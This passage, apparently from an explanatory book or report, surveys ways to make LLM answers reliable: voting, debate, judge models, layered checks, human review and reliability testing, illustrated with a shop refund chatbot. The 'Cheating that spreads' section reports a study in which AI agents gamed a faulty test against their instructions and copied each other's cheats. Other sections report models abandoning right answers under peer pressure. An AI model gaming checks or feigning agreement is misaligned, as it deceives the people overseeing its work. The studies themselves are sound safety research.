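For a third pair of models, from Princeton, the correlation rose even more, from 0.18 to 0.64. But the Princeton model was right only 54% of the time before preference optimization, which is close to guessing, and near-random answers have a low correlation.

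The larger Tulu model was ten percentage points more accurate after training, so its individual answers improved despite the higher correlation. Much of the rise in ρ means that the model had become more consistent. But when it consistently chooses a wrong answer, further runs will repeat it.

All these correlations are between runs of the same model. For different models, Begin and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.40 across four families, but only after training, so their experiment doesn't show that preference optimization makes models from different developers more alike. It also covered only two-option questions, models of up to 70 billion parameters, and DPO, not RLHF. Questions about common misconceptions may produce more shared errors than a typical customer's questions would.

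### Are the models alike, or are the questions hard?

Two models with nothing in common can still make errors on the same questions. Suppose each is right on 95% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones, and they err independently within each group. If half the questions are hard, the correlation between their errors, ρ, is still 0.30.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that differences in question difficulty could account for much of the reported similarity between models. They reanalysed answers from the two leaderboards in Kim and colleagues' study, using a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty. They then looked for agreement beyond what these estimates predicted. After they allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

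However, the method estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a misconception, it attributes their errors to the question's difficulty rather than to similarity between the models. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone, which then appeared almost independent. When they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors. The Helm data therefore can't settle whether the similarity is real. In the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer and family, and differences in subject knowledge didn't explain the clusters, so at least some of the similarity there is real.

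Kohli avoided the circularity by treating an item as hard if the 100 people had disagreed a lot about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer categories. This is good evidence that hard questions are not the only reason the judges fail together, though an item that people find easy may still be hard for models.

Knight and Leveson had already pointed out that in operation it doesn't matter why programs fail on the same input. A shop that counts votes will send the wrong answer either way. But the reason matters when the shop chooses a remedy. New voters from another developer may help if the old ones shared a misconception, but probably won't if the question is too hard for any current model or the policy is unclear.

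### Choosing voters that differ

If three copies of a model always give the same answers and are right 80% of the time, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. Three models that are each right only 75% of the time, but whose errors are independent, reach the right answer by majority vote 84.4% of the time. The most accurate models therefore don't always make the best group.

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proposes building the group one model at a time. At each step, the developer adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the right answer beyond what the group already provides. A second model from the same family may add little even if it is very accurate. If errors were independent, this procedure would pick the most accurate models. On medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews,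 it did better than choosing by accuracy alone. In one medical example, a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% got the answer right, while a group of mostly GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got it wrong.

Diversity helps most when the models are about equally good. Chen compared three models of similar accuracy with three runs of the best one. The mixed group's errors were much less correlated (0.42 against 0.80), and it scored about 2.7 percentage points higher on average. The gain varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the data, and on mathematics it was too small to distinguish from chance.

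A team with only one model can still vary its runs to make their errors less correlated. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of a small Llama model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, and the error correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Raising the temperature also helps, because it makes sampling more random. An increase from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%. At 1.5 the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped to 62%.

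Lower error correlation may do little to reduce the errors that matter most, those where models accept the same false claim. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often this happened in pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose slightly.

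The formula for two voters shows why. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If each model instead accepts 15% and ρ stays at 0.36, that share falls to 6.8%. Anyone choosing a second checker should therefore not give up much accuracy to get one from a different developer.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

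A simple majority vote treats approving a wrong answer and rejecting a good one as equally bad, but a false promise of a refund may cost a shop much more than an unnecessary referral to an employee. If the three independent checkers from the previous section review 10,000 drafts, 500 of which are wrong, rejecting a draft after one disapproval instead of two stops 48 more wrong answers but also rejects 2,309 more good ones. The stricter rule therefore saves money only if a wrong answer costs more than 48 times as much as a needless rejection.

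A strict rule gives less protection when the checkers' verdicts are correlated. Suppose all three checkers give the same verdict on half of the drafts, so ρ is 0.5. The rule that rejects a draft if any checker disapproves then lets through 52 of the 500 wrong answers instead of 4. A shop that assumed the checkers were independent would greatly underestimate how many false promises its customers receive.

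Li and Hai tested whether better thresholds help in practice. They collected 174,384 votes in which 28 models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to questions about misconceptions. They used half of the items to estimate each model's error rates and the correlations between models, chose a threshold for each group of voters, and measured the results on the other half. They calculated loss as the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the second share multiplied by how harmful that error is relative to the first.

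The average loss over a range of error costs was 60.25 for a simple majority and 52.50 for a threshold that took those costs into account but assumed the models erred independently. Including the correlations lowered it to 50.77. More than four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from deciding which mistake is worse, which a shop can do without measuring correlations. Repeated runs of a single model gave such similar verdicts that a majority of three barely reduced the loss.

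## What happens when the models see each other's answers

In a plain vote, each model answers alone and the software only counts the answers. Suppose a customer bought a kettle on 26 October, received it on 10 November and asks for a refund on 5 December. Three models count 25 days from the delivery and promise the refund. A fourth counts from the purchase, as the policy requires, and gets 40 days, which is too late. The wrong answer wins by three votes to one, and the software ignores the fourth model's reasoning. If the models could see each other's reasoning, the three might correct their mistake, but the fourth might also switch to the wrong answer because it is outnumbered.

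### A round of debate

In multi-agent debate, each model first answers the question alone. The software then copies each model's answer and reasoning into the other models' prompts and asks every model for an updated answer. It can repeat this step several times. At the end, it takes a vote, or another model reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed the best-known version in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In one of their examples, two copies of ChatGPT count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy answers 225 and the other gives the correct answer, 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy gets the number of rubies right but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560. After another exchange, it also answers 595.

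Most of the experiments used three copies of the model and two rounds of debate. On sums with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67% of the time, a vote 69% and a debate 82%. On school mathematics problems the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%, but the vote and debate results are too close to tell apart reliably. Sometimes the debate produced the right answer even though every copy started with a wrong one, which a vote can't do.

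Du and colleagues also noticed that the models were "agreeable", perhaps because of human feedback training. Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

### How much of the gain comes from the vote

A debate that ends in a vote may beat a single model just because of the vote. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of the vote from that of the discussion. They had five copies of a small model answer seven sets of questions, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after discussion. The table shows average accuracy.

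| | Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, voting beat debate overall only because of arithmetic, where voting got 99% right and two rounds of debate got 76%. On the other six sets, both averaged about 73%, with debate doing slightly better on medical and common-sense questions. Du and colleagues found the opposite result on arithmetic with ChatGPT, so the value of debate seems to depend heavily on the model and the prompts.

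Choi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect little from debate. Picture each model's belief as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The model answers by drawing a ball. When it sees its peers' answers, it adds one ball of the matching colour for each. Suppose the urn holds *n* balls, a share *p* of them in the colour of the right answer, and the model sees *m* answers that are each right with probability *p*. The expected share after the update is

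$$\frac{np + mp}{n+m} = p$$

Some discussions move a model towards the right answer and others move it away, but on average its chance of being right stays the same. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. In the experiments, the average accuracy of the individual copies did stay roughly flat from round to round.

Discussion can even remove the benefit of voting. Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time will have a correct majority 83.7% of the time. If they discuss the question until they all agree, and their average accuracy doesn't change, the group is right only 70% of the time.

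The proof assumes that models count their peers' answers without checking the reasoning, so a wrong answer influences them as much as a right one. It also assumes that a model's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the model itself. Choi and colleagues tested the effect of giving right answers more influence by using the answer key to stop any Qwen copy from changing an answer once it was right. Accuracy rose to about 83%. Without an answer key, they tried steering the copies towards the majority answer instead. This improved on ordinary debate but reached at most 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

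### When the others can check a step

Debate should work better when the models can check what a peer has written, and a calculation has more steps to check than a rough estimate. In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (September 2026) compared problems that have one right answer with rough numerical estimates, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drink. They tested 13 open models in groups of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of groups of five from 34% to 62%. On the estimates, revision changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

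However, the gain in mathematics was almost the same with one peer (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). The prompts asked for the answer before the explanation, so for most models the revision was also the first chance to reason before answering. Two models that reason first anyway gained only 3 and 7 points across the five sets of problems. No group revised its answers without seeing those of its peers, so the experiment can't show how much the peers contributed.

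Hussain and Nielbo (2026) give clearer evidence that checking matters in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. They had 23 open models answer questions alone, then showed them scripted, unanimous answers from four peers. They measured how often a model kept a right answer when the peers were wrong, and how often it switched from a wrong answer to the peers' right one.

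In mathematics and the physical sciences, models that reasoned step by step before replying to their peers kept 77.9% of their right answers, up from 70.7%, and accepted 72.5% of the corrections, up from 62.9%. Reasoning first made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. A question about a stranger's birthday depends on recall, but the refund question belongs with mathematics and the physical sciences if the policy is in the prompt, because each model can look up which date counts.

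### Giving in to the majority

When the four peers agreed on a wrong answer, Hussain and Nielbo's models often abandoned a right one:

| Right answers changed to the peers' wrong answer | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11.2% | 22.8% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 36.5% | 54.8% |
| Short factual questions | 42.5% | 71.0% |

Some of the right answers to the multiple-choice questions were lucky guesses, which a model might more easily give up. But even among right general-knowledge answers that models had kept after seeing one wrong peer, they gave up 14.7% after seeing four. The number of peers mattered more than how confident they sounded. When the four peers stated their general-knowledge answer with great certainty, the share of right answers that models gave up fell from 22.8% to 18.6%.

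Telling a model to stand by its answer also makes it less likely to accept correct answers from other models. With the strongest earlier method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general-knowledge answers but accepted 15.3 points fewer correct answers from their peers. A prompt can make a model trust its own answer more without helping it tell when that answer is right.

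Larger models may be better at resisting their peers' wrong answers, though the evidence conflicts. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that when all seven peers gave the wrong answer, models with at least 27 billion parameters adopted it 7.1% of the time, compared with 27.8% for models of up to 4 billion. The small models mostly kept their own answers only when the majority for the wrong answer was slim. Hussain and Nielbo found no link between size and resistance, but all their models had at least 14 billion parameters.

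Disagreement also stops being a useful warning sign once models have seen each other's answers. Kota proposed using agreement among separate answers to decide which questions to send to people. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, tested how discussion affects this signal. Seven models from different companies judged whether computer programs were correct, first alone and then after reading each other's verdicts and reasons. One exchange raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Before the exchange, at least one model had dissented on about two-thirds of the panel's errors, but after three rounds every wrong verdict was unanimous.

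Good arguments explain little of the increase in unanimity. Asking the judges to reconsider, without showing them other verdicts, produced about 80% of it. Showing them the verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5%. The figures for the discussion cover only 291 of the 600 programs, and these two comparisons only 280, because Shu dropped a program whenever the software couldn't read a judge's verdict. This happened more often on disputed programs. Shu advises running any outside check before the models reconsider or see each other's answers. A shop that sends disputed refund questions to an employee should likewise look for disagreement in the first, separate answers.

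A model may even agree in words only. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that those that had switched to the majority's answer still represented the premise behind their original one.

### A model as the final judge

Unlike a vote, a judging model can compare free-text answers, settle a three-way split, choose a minority answer because of its reasoning, or write a new answer. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model that combined four answers recovered between 22% and 41% of the correct answers that a vote would have rejected.

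But a judge can also overrule a majority that is right. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The debate ended in a two-to-one split on 686 of them, and the lone model was right on 175 of those. The researchers then had GPT-4o read each discussion and decide whether to overrule the majority. It correctly did so in 70 of the 175 cases where the lone model was right, but it also wrongly overruled the majority 94 times, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

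A small statistical program did better with the same discussions. It used signals such as which models had changed their answers and how much support each side's reasoning had received, along with some ratings by GPT-4o. It made 39 correct changes and 9 wrong ones, a gain of 1.7 points. However, the researchers had chosen its threshold separately for each set of questions to get the best result. With one threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

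A judge that shares the majority's misconception, as models on a judging panel often do, can discard a correct minority answer. It may also favor an answer because most models gave it, or put too much weight on the role the developer assigned to a model. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, examined 14,400 cases in which models played medical specialists and combined their opinions. In 28.8% of cases, the final answer relied on a role's authority instead of evidence. In 5.1%, an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view. An AI auditor produced these figures, and in a comparison with medical experts its false alarms far outnumbered the failures it missed, so the true rates may be lower.

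The judge can also add its own bias. *DiscernBench* (2026) compared a judge model's final decisions with a majority vote on the same three recommendations. The vote generally led to fewer unnecessary escalations but couldn't decide cases where all three recommendations differed. In a shop, a judge with this bias would send too many customers to an employee.

### Auditing the point where the reasoning parts

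A judge that reads several long arguments may miss the one step that matters. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (February 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues proposed AgentAuditor, a system that looks for that step. It splits each model's reasoning into short steps and merges steps with similar meanings, producing a tree that branches wherever the models disagree. At each fork, an auditing model reads the preceding steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the branch with the better support.

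In the kettle example, all four models agree that the shop allows 30 days, but their reasoning diverges on when that period starts. Three count from 10 November and one from 26 October. The auditor has to decide only which date the policy refers to, regardless of how many models chose each.

Yang and colleagues compared the method with a majority vote and with a judging model that reads the full reasoning. The first row gives average accuracy on four question sets after a debate, and the next two rows cover only school mathematics.

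| | Majority vote | Judging model | AgentAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 56.3% | 55.9% | 59.9% |
| Right when the majority is right | 100% | 89.6% | 97.3% |
| Right when only a minority is right | 0% | 6.7% | 65.4% |
| Tokens used per question for the decision | – | 1,762 | 973 |

AgentAuditor recovered most of the correct minority answers and rarely overruled a correct majority. The researchers had trained the auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches so that it wouldn't simply follow the majority, and this extra training may explain part of its lead over the judge. The benefit also shrinks with better models. On school mathematics, the gain over voting was 3.3 to 4.1 percentage points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. And if every model makes the same mistake, such as counting from the delivery date,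 the tree has no fork where the auditor could find it.

### Cheating that spreads

A chatbot that confuses the delivery date with the purchase date makes an honest mistake. A system cheats when it breaks a task's rules to satisfy whatever measures success. A support system would be cheating if it marked complaints as resolved without answering them because its score depended on the number resolved. Better information can prevent the mistake, but it won't stop the cheating while the score still rewards it.

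*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether cheating spreads among AI agents, which are models that can use tools and carry out tasks. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in total and fixed the design and analysis of each experiment in advance. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if the task was impossible. Vaid identified cheating from the submitted code, so the results don't depend on guesses about what an agent intended.

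When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled as accepted or rejected. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated, but 94% did once it showed a teammate's cheating program as accepted. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted.

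Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected cheats in the record also cheated. An honest teammate's warning worked much better when the cheat in the record had no label (20% of agents cheated) than when it was marked as accepted (82%). A developer whose guardrail blocks a bad answer may therefore want to keep that answer out of any record that other models read, although Vaid didn't test this.

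In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Agents were given a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

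The other agents seem to have taken the acceptance label as permission, since they copied the same cheat less often when the label was different or missing. But many copied it even when it was marked as rejected, and they may have done so because it gave them a way to pass a test that all honest programs failed.

About 80% of the agents ran on one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw one. Every task was a programming problem that an agent couldn't pass honestly, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% therefore doesn't estimate how often a support chatbot would copy another's false promise.

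## What is gained by combining the remedies, and what it costs

A shop can combine the remedies by using a model trained on human feedback, taking a vote among several runs, checking the winning answer against the refund policy and having an employee look at whatever the check flags. Engineers have long built other systems in layers like this. In *Why Generative AI Fails*, Gorbunova compares fact checks to the sensors in a machine, and additional models to backup parts that keep it running when one part breaks.

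### Three layers that each miss 20%

Three checks in a row work like the earlier panel, in which any one of three checkers could reject a draft. If each check misses 20% of wrong answers and their misses are independent, 0.8% of wrong answers, or 4 out of 500, get past all three.

Now suppose that one error in ten is of a kind that every check misses, such as a promise that agrees with an outdated copy of the policy. Each check still misses 20% of errors overall, so it must miss one in nine of the rest. If those misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

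$$0.1 + 0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^3 \approx 10.1\%$$

When the checks share some failures, 51 of the 500 wrong drafts get past all three, nearly 13 times as many as when the checks fail independently, although each check is just as accurate on its own. A fourth check would cut the share of wrong drafts that get through from 0.8% to 0.16% if failures were independent, but would leave it at about 10% if some were shared. The rate at which models fail together limits a vote in the same way.

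A developer gains most from combining layers that fail for different reasons. A second language model may misread the policy just as the first one did, while a program that subtracts the stored purchase date from today's date avoids that mistake, provided someone has entered the current time limit. Each added check also causes more false alarms, which is a reason to drop one that catches few errors that the others miss.

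### Correcting an error or withholding an answer

A layer can replace a wrong answer with a right one, or it can withhold the answer. Both make the delivered answers more reliable, but only a replacement answers the customer's question. A vote can do either, depending on how much agreement the shop requires. The table assumes five runs of a model that answers the refund question correctly 70% of the time.

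| Per 100 customers | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Wrong answers as a share of those delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| Majority of five | 84 | 16 | 0 | 16% |
| At least four agree | 53 | 3 | 44 | 5.5% |
| All five agree | 17 | 0.2 | 83 | 1.4% |

The majority vote corrects errors, giving 14 more customers the right answer. Requiring a fourth vote corrects no more errors but removes another 13 wrong answers along with 31 right ones, so fewer customers get the right answer than from a single unchecked run. Whether this is worthwhile depends mostly on what happens to the 44 customers whose answers the shop withholds.

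InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a 2026 benchmark of six such layers. Voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not recover accuracy. Fixed checks did better than paid models, and the first step, data extraction, limited how many records the system could deliver. InfoQ recommends replacing generation with a lookup where possible, fixing extraction before adding checks, and tracking yield (how much usable output is left at the end) as well as accuracy.

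This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, in which voting raised accuracy. The kind of task may explain the difference, because mistakes in reading a record, such as taking a delivery date for a purchase date, are more likely to be repeated across votes than mistakes in mathematics.

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) supports the advice to give software the fixed work. Every output of an early prototype was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, the agreed specification for the records. In the new version, software builds each record from the original log, and the model only answers specific questions, such as which section a record belongs in. The software then uses the record's identifier to match each answer to its record. Compliance with the specification rose from 0% to 100%. That figure covers only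 the structure of the records, so the model could still choose the wrong section.

Withheld answers can also show a developer what to fix. Dianhuan Lin, an engineer at the software company Datadog, argues in QCon San Francisco's *LLM Flip-Flops* (2026) that answers tend to change between runs when evidence is incomplete or a policy is ambiguous, and that human experts may disagree about the same cases. If the shop's votes keep splitting over orders that arrived late, the policy may not make clear when the 30 days begin. Adding a sentence to clarify this could then help more than another layer.

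### How many answers reach a person

When remedies are combined, a person usually makes the final check. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI agent systems in use across 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate their work.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how many cases people would have to review to reach a given reliability. They had 16 AI systems answer 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence. The researchers accepted answers above a confidence threshold and assumed that a clinician would handle the rest, with a 90% success rate. If the AI keeps a share *c* of the cases and gets a share *a* of those right, then

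$$\text{reliability} = c\,a + (1-c)\times 0.9$$

They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. The table shows four of the systems.

| | Right with no review | Right on the half it was most confident about | Cases sent to a person for a 76% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 83.1% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 83.7% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 79.2% | 39.2% |
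| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 74.5% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review because its confidence is a poorer guide to which answers are wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and no threshold was good enough unless it sent every answer to review.

Opus 5 needs so much human review to get from 75.7% to 76% because the researchers wanted to be 95% sure of meeting the target on new cases. That required a margin, so the estimated reliability of Opus 5 with review was 83.9%. GLM-5.2, another of the 16 systems, had too little margin. It sent only 10.9% of cases to people and reached an estimated 76.2%, but with 375 test cases the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 72.5%.

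At a target of 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of cases to a clinician. No target above 90% was reachable, because the clinicians were assumed to be right only 90% of the time. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still meet the 76% target if clinicians were right in at least 67.7% of the cases they reviewed, while GPT-5.4's would need them to be right in at least 80.5%.

### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

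A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may simply agree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The reviewers caught 82% of misspelt numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of a table, but only 31% of errors they could spot only by applying a rule from the instructions. A delivery date in the purchase date field is like a wrong-cell error if the employee knows which date counts, but if they have to work that out, it is more like an error that requires applying a rule.

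A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear difference. Reviewers who also had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, perhaps to save effort, but they rejected fewer good ones too, so overall accuracy did not fall. People sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested judgements about tutoring, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions where the AI's label was wrong, and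 lay people on 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer of these mistakes.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors could consult ChatGPT's advice on six cases and were free to reject it. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that they scored 73.3% when the advice on three cases contained planted errors and 84.9% when it contained none.

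An employee who reviews flagged answers has an advantage over the people in these experiments, because the flag itself is a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a warning of this kind on 72 doctors. They were given six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

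Flagged answers are also the difficult ones, and people may not do better on them than the model did. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave lay people the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly and the people 28.4%. When people saw the model's two most likely answers with explanations, they reached 38.3%, but most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. Where the model was wrong, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The test questions included graduate-level science. A shop employee who knows the refund policy should do much better on refunds, but a temporary worker who has never read it might not.

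Reviewers don't always agree with each other, or with automatic checks, on what counts as a failure. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 outputs of an AI application and agreed on 83% of them. One reviewer agreed with the automatic check on 67%, slightly more than chance would produce, and the other on 63%, no better than chance.

### The bill for a vote of five and a checker

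A vote of five runs followed by a checker takes six model calls per question instead of one. If the shop gets 10,000 questions a month and each call costs one cent, model costs rise from $100 to $600 a month. If each call takes two seconds, the customer waits four seconds instead of two when the five runs happen at the same time, or 12 seconds when they happen one after another.

A vote that runs in parallel takes as long as its slowest run. If one run in 20 takes ten seconds, 23% of five-run votes will include at least one that slow.

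The shop can save some runs by starting with three and adding the other two only if those disagree. On a yes-or-no question this always gives the same result as the full vote, because three matching answers are already a majority of five. A model that is right 70% of the time then needs 4.3 runs on average, and one that is right 95% of the time needs 3.3.

The employee's review time may cost more than all the model calls. If a flagged answer takes three minutes to review and the employee earns $20 an hour, each flag costs $1. The checker from the earlier examples flags 10% of good answers, so even if the vote removed every error, the shop would still pay $1,000 a month to review false alarms. At these prices, halving the false alarm rate would save almost as much money as making all the model calls free.

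### Showing that failures are rare

A company that has paid to combine these remedies will want to know how reliable the resulting system is. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition from software engineering. Reliability is the probability that a system completes a given number of future tasks without a failure, when the mix of tasks matches what real users bring. A benchmark score doesn't measure this if the benchmark's mix of questions differs from the users'.

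With a failure rate of one in 1,000, the shop has almost no chance of getting through a month of 10,000 questions without a failure. At one in 100,000, the chance is about 90%. Engineers call this second level of reliability "five nines" because the system is right 99.999% of the time.

To show five nines (99.999% reliability) with 95% confidence, the shop would need about 300,000 answers in a row without a mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/100,000, this falls to 5% when *n* is about 300,000. At 10,000 questions a month, the test would take two and a half years, and someone would have to check every answer.

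Measuring the rate precisely takes even longer. The standard error of a measured failure rate is about √(*p*/*n*). To get it down to a tenth of the rate itself, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that a tester needs

$$n \approx \frac{p}{\varepsilon^2} = \frac{10^{-5}}{(10^{-6})^2} = 10^7$$

or 10 million trials, which would take the shop 83 years of customers' questions. If each trial is a vote of five, it also means 50 million model runs.

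Kim and colleagues replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems with blanks, then filled in the blanks to make about 100,000 versions of each problem. They tested three small models, taking a majority vote on each version. The failures clustered heavily around particular values. In one problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of a Qwen model's failures came from versions with 1 cup of water in the ratio. The model tended to convert the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem hadn't asked for. On another problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b came when a fraction was 2/7, and on a third, 81% of the failures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came when an area was 35.

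Adding votes made the clusters sharper because it removed occasional mistakes and left those a model makes nearly every time. This is the risk identified in the layer calculation.

Clustering also makes testing cheaper. The researchers' software first samples all versions evenly, notes which values appear in the failures, and then samples those values more often. After ten rounds, it corrects for the uneven sampling by giving each failure a weight:

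$$\text{estimated failure rate} = \frac{f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{chance under even sampling}}{\text{chance under new sampling}}$$

Here *n* is the number of trials, *f* is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the weight *w* is the probability of picking that version from the originals divided by the probability of picking it in the test. If a kind of question makes up one in 1,000 of the originals but half of the test, each failure on it counts as 1/500 of a failure.

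In the best case, this method needed 156 times fewer trials than sampling evenly to reach an equally precise estimate. Most savings were far smaller, between about 2 and 17 times, and the method helped little where failures were spread out. It also revealed differences that an ordinary benchmark would not show. On one problem, with 16 votes, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and the Qwen model 0.061%, though both would score 100% after rounding.

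The experiment covered only small models and problems with a fixed template, and the researchers simulated repeated votes by drawing from a stored set of answers. Customers' questions have no such template, but a shop can still vary the factors it knows about, such as purchase dates, delivery dates and product types, and test most heavily where the first failures appear. A good place to start would be orders placed more than 30 days ago but received less than 30 days ago.

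## Are these remedies patches or fixes?

Critics think that all the remedies are more or less patches. They argue that a remedy acts only after the model has made an error, covers only the kinds of error developers already know about, and leaves the source of the errors unchanged. For example, a shop that finds its chatbot mistaking delivery dates for purchase dates can add a check for that mistake, but if the chatbot invents a restocking fee the next month, the shop will have to add another check.

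The computer scientist Artur d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *AI beyond ChatGPT*, makes the first two parts of the charge. He describes how a chatbot falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited an article that didn't exist, and argues that nobody can solve such problems "after the event and case-by-case". He also objects that human feedback training costs too much and exposes raters to disturbing material. The third part is clearest in *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System*, a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site. It argues that tests, filters and human feedback all act on a model's behaviour, not on the internal states where its errors form.

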